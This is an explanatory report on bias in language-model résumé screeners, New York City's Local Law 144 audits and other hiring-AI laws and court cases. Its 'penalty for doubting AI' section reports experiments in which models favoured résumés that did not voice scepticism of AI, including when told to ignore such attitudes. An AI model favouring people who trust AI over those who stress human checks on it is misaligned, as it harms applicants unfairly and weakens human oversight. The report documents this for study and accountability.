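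Names account for only part of that gap. The female versions also contained words such as "empathetic", and the male versions words such as "decisive". In a smaller test, both versions had the same descriptive words. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in that test, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. A chatbot that rewrites a résumé could remove these descriptive words or add more, but this experiment didn't test that.

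A bias can go unnoticed when prompts are bare. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic context, they found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, according to Keita and colleagues' review of their work.

### Disability, age and dialect

Many employers ask applicants about disability to monitor diversity. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, gave language models candidates who were identical except for their answers to that question. The models consistently favoured candidates who said they had no disability, even over those who preferred not to answer.

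An employer can prevent this by keeping the answers out of the screener's prompt, but that won't help when the résumé itself reveals a disability. In an experiment by Glazko and colleagues, GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it listed disability-related awards.

The evidence on age is much weaker. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether organisations benefit more from hiring older or younger workers, and nine favoured older workers, mostly by small margins. Agreeing with a general statement is very different from screening résumés, so these answers may not predict how the models would treat older applicants.

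Applicants can also lose out because of their dialect. Keita and colleagues cite work by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. A chatbot would probably rewrite such text in standard English, which might help the applicant get past a biased screener but wouldn't remove the bias.

### The penalty for doubting AI

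An applicant's opinion of AI can also affect the result. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) took 566 real résumés and had GPT-4o rewrite the introductory paragraph of each in four ways. One version expressed trust in AI, one described using AI without taking a position, one didn't mention it, and one stressed human judgement and the need to check AI's work. Seven models then compared pairs of versions of the same résumé, with each pair shown in both orders.

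All seven models chose the neutral version more often than the sceptical one. The neutral version's wins minus its losses ranged from 16% of comparisons for Claude 3 Haiku to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. If there are no ties, 81% means about 90 wins in every 100 comparisons. The version that didn't mention AI also beat the sceptical version with all seven models, by 6% to 62% on the same measure. Open enthusiasm helped less reliably, as some models chose the neutral version more often than the trusting one.

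Familiarity with AI is a legitimate advantage in some jobs, but GPT-4o showed similar preferences when the candidates were chefs or fitness workers. The sceptical paragraphs also used space on AI oversight that could have gone to other strengths, which may explain part of the penalty.

The penalty was much smaller when the models compared two different candidates from the same field. The neutral version's lead over the sceptical version was then only 3% to 6% for six of the models and 17% for Claude 3 Haiku. Qualifications usually decided the outcome, so a remark about checking AI's work would matter mainly when the candidates were closely matched.

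Telling the screener to ignore attitudes to AI didn't solve the problem. With that instruction, GPT-4o chose the version that didn't mention AI over the sceptical one 82% of the time, up from 13% without it.

### Who uses AI to write applications?

Most surveys that compare groups ask about AI in general, not about job applications. The gap between men and women seems small. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that men's use of generative AI at work was 4.1 points higher than women's across 35 European countries, but it cites later research that found much smaller differences by late 2025. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 29% of male workers and 32% of female workers said they hadn't used AI in the previous week.

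Age differences are less clear. The Census Bureau reports that 34% of workers aged 18 to 49 used AI to write communications, documentation or instructions, compared with 29% of those aged 50 and over. A survey of 1,645 US workers by the job site iHire (2025) also found that younger people used AI more in their job searches. But in a 2026 survey of 600 people by the résumé builder Enhancv, 45% of people in their fifties had used AI to write a résumé, the same share as people in their twenties. Enhancv recruited its respondents through a website for online tasks, so the older ones were probably more comfortable with technology than most people their age.

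Education is more clearly linked to AI use. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI*, based on a nationally representative survey, found more use among people with more education. ZipRecruiter's *AI-Powered Job Seekers Are Twice as Likely to Land an Offer* reports the same pattern among job seekers, though it may not hold for women.

People who write in a second language may use AI more than native speakers. *Understanding University Students' Use of Generative AI* (2025) found this among university students, with no difference between men and women.

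Some people avoid AI by choice. Graduating students in NACE's survey mentioned environmental concerns, doubts about accuracy and a dislike of AI, according to Kogod School of Business' *Student Concerns About AI Tempering Their Use of It in Job Search* (2026). A model screener could score such applicants lower because they wrote their own text, and lower still if they mentioned their doubts.

### Does AI writing narrow the gaps or widen them?

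The best evidence that algorithmic writing help narrows gaps between applicants is a field experiment by van Inwegen and Munyikwa, in which employers hired jobseekers who had the help 8% more often than those who didn't. The help reduced errors most for people whose first language wasn't English. Employers could see that improvement, but the experiment doesn't establish that these applicants' chances of being hired rose most.

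A newer working paper by Cao and Li (2025) found that ChatGPT eroded native English speakers' advantage on the freelancing website Upwork, according to *Levelling the playing field*, an article from IREUS, a research institute at the National University of Singapore. In both cases, people did the hiring. Employers who reject text that seems AI-written could cancel these gains, particularly if they use detectors that mistake second-language writers' own work for AI text.

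Readers who don't use a detector can also suspect some groups more than others. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) found some evidence that readers suspect men of using AI more often than they suspect women.

A preference for machine text would widen a gap if the disadvantaged group used AI less. Suppose two groups are equally qualified, and using AI raises anyone's chance of selection by a proportion b. If u₁ is the share of AI users in the group that uses it less, and u₂ is the share in the other group, then

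relative selection rate = (1 + b × u₁)/(1 + b × u₂)

With b at 40%, as in the earlier shortlist example, and AI use at 40% and 50%, the first group's selection rate is 1.16/1.20 of the second group's, or about 3% lower. If use were 20% and 60%, it would be 13% lower. The surveys mostly suggest smaller differences in use than this, so the effect on groups may be modest. The effect on individuals is larger, since applicants without AI had a 29% lower chance of selection in the shortlist example.

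The 40% is probably too high for full applications. Pagan and colleagues found small differences between writer models, which suggests that access to better ones would add little. If second-language writers use AI more, a preference for machine text may even help them.

Data on job offers can't yet show which applicants lose most. In ZipRecruiter's survey, 76% of frequent AI users had received an offer, compared with 33% of people who avoided AI. But ZipRecruiter acknowledges that AI users may also have more resources, connections and confidence.

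### Are human recruiters less biased?

A biased screener may still be an improvement if it replaces a more biased recruiter. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, applicants with White names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black names. In Kline, Rose and Walters's later experiment with 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names reduced the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Keita and colleagues also cite a review of more than 140 studies in 30 countries that found widespread racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring, with little change over time. Another review found that discrimination against disabled and older candidates was at least as severe as racial and ethnic discrimination.

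GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 percentage points is about the same as the human one in absolute terms, but much smaller in relative terms. Because GPT-3.5 invited 91% of candidates, a Black candidate's chance of an invitation was only about 2% lower than a White candidate's, whereas in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment it was a third lower. A stricter screener could produce a larger relative gap.

Based on these figures, replacing recruiters with a recent chat model would probably reduce discrimination against Black applicants, but might introduce a smaller bias against White or male applicants. However, the comparison is between laboratory tests of models and the decisions of real employers. It also provides little evidence about disabled applicants, whom both people and models appear to disadvantage.

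### Do people correct a biased model?

Most employers who use a screener say that a person makes the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether that removes the bias. They gave 528 people in the US, recruited online, four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Four of the candidates were qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. The researchers controlled which AI recommendations the participants saw.

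For high-status jobs, 49% of the shortlists were mostly White when there were no AI recommendations. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. People also copied the AI's bias when it was less extreme. When the AI favoured White candidates 74% of the time, 75% of the shortlists were mostly White.

A mostly White shortlist had two White candidates and one other. When 90% of shortlists were mostly White, White candidates took about 1.9 of the three places on average (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1), up from 1.5. That is a large increase, but smaller than a reader might expect from the 90% figure alone.

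Even people who thought the recommendations were poor often followed them. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these people were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a mostly White shortlist than when they had no AI advice.

The qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants had little reason to disagree with the AI. Professional recruiters who knew the job might overrule it more often when it ranked a stronger candidate low, if they read that far down the list.

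## What does New York City's Local Law 144 require, and what has it found?

Local Law 144 requires New York City employers that use some kinds of hiring software to commission a yearly audit comparing the software's results by sex and by race or ethnicity, publish a summary of the audit, and tell applicants about the software. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. Few employers have published audits. Those audits mostly report small differences between groups, but employers largely decide whether the law applies to them. The audits can't detect a preference for machine-written text unless AI use differs by sex, race or ethnicity.

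### Which tools count?

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to *automated employment decision tools* (AEDTs). A tool is an AEDT if it uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score, a recommendation or a ranking, and the employer uses that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" when screening people for a job or a promotion.

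An LLM that scores résumés easily meets the technical part of this definition. DCWP's rules add that a computer must work out at least some of the inputs to use or how much each one matters, so a filter for keywords that a recruiter typed in probably doesn't count.

The part about decision-making is much less clear. Under DCWP's rules, a tool substantially assists or replaces a decision only if the employer

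- relies on its output alone,
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or
- uses its output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

The first draft of the rules also covered employers who used the output to "modify" such a conclusion, but DCWP dropped that word from the second draft.

Suppose a screener ranks 250 applications, and a recruiter reads the top 40 and picks ten people because of their experience. The employer could argue that the law doesn't apply because experience counted for more than the score. But the score alone determined which 210 applications nobody read, and for those applicants the employer seems to have relied on nothing else. The law's wording leaves room for both arguments, and the employer is the first to choose between them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this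 "unfettered discretion", which is slightly too strong, since DCWP can disagree with an employer once it finds out about the tool.

The rules also treat a recommendation as having little influence if the employer officially gives it little weight. But in the experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, people often followed AI recommendations even when they thought the recommendations were poor.

The law covers jobs based at least partly at an office in the city, and fully remote jobs attached to an office there. It doesn't cover software that searches a résumé database or invites people to apply, because those people haven't yet applied for a specific job.

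### Audits, notices and penalties

An independent auditor must have audited the tool within the past year. The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the software vendor or have a financial interest in either. But DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the agency doesn't approve auditors. A public commenter on DCWP's official rules page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, warned that auditing is itself an unregulated business and that auditors might favour large clients.

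A vendor can arrange one audit for many customers, though each employer remains responsible for complying. The auditor normally uses records of how the tool treated real applicants. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data instead, but DCWP has set no standard for statistical significance or for test data. Auditors aren't allowed to infer applicants' sex or race, for example from their names. They leave out anyone whose sex or race is unknown, and the summary gives only how many people were left out for this reason.

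The employer has to publish a summary of the audit on its website or link to it there. The summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants and the results for each group.

Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and say which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group that had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year, objected that this would slow urgent hiring. However, DCWP lets an employer post one general notice on its website and, ten business days later, start using the tool for any vacancy. This removes most of the delay but makes the notice easy for applicants to miss.

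The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process or a reasonable accommodation, which other laws may require. Under the rules, the employer doesn't have to provide an alternative process, so DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) is misleading when it describes a right to "opt out".

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so 30 days would cost an employer at most $44,000 (500 + 29 × 1,500). Each failure to notify an applicant is also a separate violation, so if hundreds of people apply for a job, the fines for not notifying them could exceed those for the missing audit.

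The law does not require an employer to change or stop using a tool because of a bad audit result. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

### How auditors calculate the impact ratio

For a tool that selects people or sorts them into categories, the auditor compares selection rates:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

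DCWP's rules include a sample audit in which 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%) advance, giving women an impact ratio of 0.98. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race, such as Hispanic women, but may leave out any group with less than 2% of the data. The required audit doesn't cover age or disability, although the laboratory evidence of bias against disabled applicants is fairly consistent.

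For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and then calculates the share of each group above it, which the rules call the *scoring rate*:

impact ratio = group's scoring rate ÷ scoring rate of the group with the highest rate

In DCWP's sample audit of a "culture fit" score, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.82.

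The median is an odd place to measure, because most employers interview far fewer than half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, but if the 20 highest scores all belong to men, an employer who interviews the top 20 will interview no women. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that the measure can't reliably detect bias because it misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They make the same criticism of an earlier draft of the rules, which compared groups' average scores.

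When a group is small, one person's score can also change its ratio a lot. The lowest ratio in the "culture fit" example is 0.33, for Asian women. Three of the 12 Asian women (25%) scored above the median, compared with 75% of each of the two highest-scoring groups, one of which had four people. If one more Asian woman had scored above the median, the ratio would have been 0.44. The rules don't require auditors to report a margin of error.

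### What pooled data can hide

Several employers can rely on one audit of their combined data, even if they used the tool for different types of job. An employer that already uses the tool has to contribute its own records. Suppose two employers use the same screener and each receives applications from 100 men and 100 women:

| | Men who advance | Women who advance | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
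| Employer A | 60 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 30 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 |

This could be a particular problem with LLM screeners, because each employer may give the model a different job description and rubric. An employer could publish the combined ratio of 1.0 while advancing women half as often as men. The rules also require a new audit every year but not when a vendor replaces the underlying model, which may happen more than once a year.

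*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law and its rules also don't specify whether an audit covers the tool alone, the whole hiring process or part of it. If recruiters choose whom to interview from the screener's list, an audit of the interviewees measures the recruiters' decisions as well as the screener's.

### Where the four-fifths threshold comes from

Local Law 144 doesn't require a tool to reach an impact ratio of 0.8 or any other value. The 0.8 threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines' *four-fifths rule*, agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. DCWP says its calculations are consistent with the section of the guidelines that contains this rule, but it didn't adopt the threshold.

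The federal guidelines may soon be withdrawn. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had requested that opinion and planned to rescind the parts of the guidelines that interpret the law, with final action projected for November 2026, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review.

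Rescinding the guidelines wouldn't change New York's calculation, because the city's own rules contain the formula. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) explains that employers would also still be liable for *disparate impact*, where a policy that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. But readers of an audit would lose the official source of the 0.8 benchmark.

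### Auditing a screener that prefers AI-written text

Suppose a screener passes 40% of AI-written applications and 20% of human-written ones, and that men and women are equally qualified. If u is the share of a group that uses AI, then

selection rate = 40% × u + 20% × (1 − u)

The audit result depends entirely on how AI use differs between the groups:

| Men using AI | Women using AI | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
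|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 40% | 30% | 28% | 0.93 |
| 90% | 30% | 38% | 26% | 0.68 |

In every row, an applicant who writes without AI has half the chance of one who uses it. If men and women use AI at the same rate, this gap doesn't appear in the audit. If half of men use AI, the ratio falls below 0.8 only when fewer than 20% of women do. Surveys generally find a much smaller difference between men and women, so a screener with this preference would probably have a ratio well above 0.8 by sex. A comparison by race could reveal more, but only if AI use differed enough between racial groups.

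A weaker preference is even harder to detect. If using AI raised an applicant's chance by 40% instead of doubling it, the ratio would be 0.82 even when 90% of men and 30% of women used AI.

An employer couldn't tell the cause from a low ratio either. An employer with a ratio of 0.68 might suspect that the screener was reacting to women's names, and so remove all names from the applications. The ratio would stay at 0.68, because this screener responds only to the writing.

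Differences in AI use can also hide sex bias. Suppose the screener passes women 15% less often than men with equivalent applications, but 80% of women and 50% of men use AI. Women's selection rate is then 30.6% (0.85 × 36%) and men's is 30%. The impact ratio is 0.98, with men selected slightly less often.

The audit misses a preference based on writing because the city designed it to measure differences by sex and race. An auditor could go beyond the law's minimum calculations and compare applications by how people wrote them, but employers seldom have reliable records of who used AI.

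### How many employers have published audits?

Very few employers published audits in the law's first months. Groves and colleagues (2024), cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, found 19 in the first six months. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports, which means fewer than 5% of the employers had posted one, and 13 notices to applicants.

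The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might be ignoring the law. An outsider can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring software is fair, because an employer that gets a poor result may never publish it. The employer can stop using the tool, or change how it uses the tool and decide that the law no longer applies. The published results are therefore probably better than the average tool's would be.

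The published figures may also be unreliable. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, collected audits under the law and found problems with how reliable the data are and which groups the audits include. They work for Eticas.ai, which developed software for these audits, so they have a commercial interest in better audits.

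### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

DCWP checked 32 companies for compliance and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations involved the quality of the bias audits, the bias auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting.

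The 17 violations found among the 32 companies were only potential ones, and one company can have several, so they don't establish that 17 companies broke the law. The sample also wasn't typical. Researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified the 32 companies because the companies had published audits, which most employers in Wright and colleagues' study had not done. DCWP's checks missed possible problems even where the documents were public, but the finding can't be used to estimate how many employers avoid the law altogether.

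DCWP relied mostly on complaints to find violations. In the *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the agency's head at the time told the City Council that DCWP hadn't received many. She also said that the agency wasn't an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed.

The low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying. When the Comptroller's auditors made test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. DCWP also asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which an applicant is unlikely to know if the employer never gave notice.

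DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and one partially. These included tracking complaints better and reviewing published audits more closely. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found. So DCWP may get better at checking employers who publish audits, but those who publish nothing still face little risk unless someone complains.

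### Has enforcement changed in 2026?

DCWP now has more capacity to enforce the law, with a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. The new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decision-making one of his early priorities. WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated employment decision tools they use.

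There is no clear evidence yet that greater capacity has led to tougher enforcement of Local Law 144. In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described enforcement as quiet, but warned employers not to conclude from this that their risk was low.

The rules appear unchanged. DCWP's page for them gives an effective date of July 5, 2023 and shows no later amendment. A newer law, City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but doesn't change what private employers have to do.

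### The case for the law

Supporters of Local Law 144 value it partly because it came first. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the US and an example of local government acting when there is no broad national legislation. Connecticut has since drawn on similar laws but does not require audits.

A better argument is that Local Law 144 normally requires records of real applicants, whereas most research on LLM screeners uses invented candidates or résumés from people who never applied for the job in question. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* emphasises that employers must account for how their systems behave towards "the actual population of job seekers". If more employers published audits, the results could help show whether the biases found in laboratories also occur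 in real hiring.

The law also regulates software more strictly than human recruiters. One person who commented on the draft rules argued that a recruiter may reject a CV after ten seconds and leave no record of why, so nobody can audit the decision. The gap in callbacks between White and Black names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment is equivalent to an impact ratio of about 0.67. An employer whose recruiters behaved like that wouldn't have to publish anything under the law, whereas one that used a much fairer screener might have to publish an audit every year. This difference is a reason to measure human decisions too, and it could discourage employers from replacing biased recruiters with better software.

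Publishing an audit could have legal consequences even though the city doesn't require employers to act on the results. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* connects the audits with a change to New York State's anti-discrimination law on disparate impact. An applicant who brought a disparate impact claim might use a low published impact ratio as evidence. That gives employers a reason to fix a biased tool, but also a reason to decide that the tool isn't an AEDT.

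## What do other laws and the courts require?

None of the main European or US laws on hiring software expressly requires anyone to check whether a screener favours machine-written text. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it will require vendors to test recruitment software for accuracy and robustness, but that duty doesn't start until December 2027. Most of the other laws either prohibit discrimination against protected groups or give applicants information and a chance to object. Discrimination against protected groups is also the concern behind New York City's Local Law 144.

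| Law | Position in December 2026 | Duty to test accuracy or robustness | Duty to compare protected groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Recruitment rules start on 2 December 2027 | Yes, mainly for the vendor | Partly, through checks for bias in data |
| EU and UK data-protection law | In force, with looser UK limits since February 2026 | Not expressly | No |
| Illinois HB 3773 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No | No, but a discriminatory effect is illegal |
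| California civil rights rules | In force since 1 October 2025 | No | No, but testing counts as evidence |
| California privacy rules | Apply to hiring from 1 January 2027 | Only to use one exception | Only to use one exception |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | No | No |

### The EU's accuracy rule

The AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The duties for such software were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect a few days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies to the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Those sections contain the testing duties.

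Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The vendor must state the accuracy in the instructions and test the system against measures it has chosen in advance. But the Act doesn't define accuracy for a résumé screener, and an overall figure may not show that the screener favors machine-written text. Suppose a vendor tests a screener on 500 AI-written and 500 human-written résumés that recruiters have already graded. If the screener misjudges 20 of the AI-written résumés and 80 of the human-written ones, the vendor can truthfully report 90% accuracy, although the error rate is four times as high for human-written résumés.

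The Act's robustness provision is more promising, because a vendor could test for the preference directly by rewriting a résumé without changing its facts and checking whether the score changes. The Act requires resilience to errors and inconsistencies, and to inputs designed to make a model fail. This wording covers hidden text more clearly than polished prose, so a lot depends on the technical standards and on how strictly regulators interpret them.

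The Act's rules on data come closer to requiring a comparison of protected groups. Vendors must examine their training and test data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The amending regulation makes this easier by extending the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

An employer that buys a screener has lighter duties than its provider, such as following the instructions, monitoring the system and telling applicants about it. But an employer that prompts a general chatbot to screen résumés may count as the provider of a high-risk system, and would then have to do the testing itself. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The Act exempts some minor tools but none that profile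 people, so few screeners are likely to qualify.

### Decisions without a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already limits automated hiring. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly, and the regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. Explicit consent is one exception, but an employer relying on it must let applicants contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

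This rule may cover ranking software even though a recruiter makes the final choice. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. A recruiter who opens only the applications at the top of a ranked list draws very strongly on the scores when passing over the rest. The case concerned loans, so a court might not treat a shortlist the same way.

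The UK loosened its version of the rule with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets employers make solely automated decisions on most lawful grounds if they tell applicants and offer human review. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

Human review could help someone who wrote their own application, since the reviewer may not share the model's preference. It wouldn't reveal that preference, though, because the reviewer sees one rejected application and detecting it requires comparing many. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, but a screener can undervalue a résumé without getting any fact in it wrong.

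### Illinois, California and Colorado

Illinois made it a civil rights violation to use AI in employment decisions if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group, even if the employer didn't intend it. The law also requires employers to notify employees that they use AI, but it is unclear how and when they have to tell applicants. The details depend on state rules, and the Washington Legal Foundation reports that the state had postponed its rulemaking as of June 2026. The law doesn't require employers to test for discriminatory effects, so an employer who doesn't test violates it only if its use of AI has such an effect.

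California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated decision systems and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. They don't require testing for bias, but a court can consider whether an employer tested and how well. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, also allows evidence of bias testing to be considered.

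The state's privacy regulations apply to hiring from January 2027, and cover larger businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions. Applicants get notice and a right to opt out. An employer can refuse the opt-out if it uses the system only to assess how well people would do the job, and if the system "works for the business's purpose" and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on this exception needs some basis for believing its screener works. A good test could show that the screener favors machine writing, but the regulations don't specify a test. An employer whose recruiters actually review the output doesn't need the exception.

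Colorado went furthest in 2024, but it replaced its AI law in May 2026, before the law took effect. The original would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess their systems every year, including how they measured performance and what limitations they knew of. The new law, SB 26-189, "eliminates the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination", according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* confirms that it also drops the annual assessments.

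Colorado's narrowed AI law now mostly requires disclosure and record-keeping for tools that materially influence important decisions. Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* says that the law covers job applicants. Someone who gets an adverse decision can correct inaccurate information and, in some cases, have a person reconsider the decision. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that many likely users of such tools are exempt and that individuals can't sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the January start date could move because xAI has a legal challenge pending.

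### Can a vendor be liable? *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's platform and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday, which argues that it only sells software and that its customers decide whom to reject.

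Federal discrimination laws apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can be such an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. It doesn't matter whether a person or a program performs the function. She gave the example of a vendor whose tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the employers' knowledge. Unless the vendor was liable as an agent, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

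At that stage the court had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, and it still hasn't decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. What survives is disparate impact, and that part of the case has grown:

- In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over across the country to join the age claim.
- In March 2026, she held that the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, as well as employees, bring disparate impact claims, according to HR Dive (2026).
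- In June, she allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct there, whether or not its customers are liable.
- In July, she refused Workday an early appeal on the age ruling, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

In September, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them bring the race, sex, age and disability claims as class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

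Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of those people. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. The second argument is weak because most applications to either group would fail even if the software were biased. According to the plaintiffs' figures in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), employers using Workday received over 356 million applications in 2024 and made over 27 million offers, so about 92% of applications led to no offer. A useful test would compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants, but Workday says the data from discovery don't include age.

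Those data are hard to get. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday didn't have to hand over its own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) advises companies to organise their testing this way. The judge also declined to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. If a vendor's tests, organised in the same way, showed a preference for machine-written text, the vendor might be able to keep the finding private.

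The case could still affect how vendors treat writing style. One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job advertisement and the application and rates the match from "strong" to "low", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). An applicant might improve that rating by having a chatbot restate their experience in the advertisement's terms. None of the claims is about this, but a vendor that can be liable for its screener's effects has more reason to find out what affects the scores. The vendor can also do this more cheaply than thousands of customers working separately.

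### Is a match score a consumer report?

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI in a California state court in January 2026, mainly under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 law on companies that compile reports about people. Their suit makes no discrimination claims. According to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), they allege that Eightfold gathers data from sources such as social media profiles and sells employers rankings of candidates, without giving applicants a chance to correct mistakes. Their central argument, according to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), is that Eightfold's "Match Score" is itself a consumer report.

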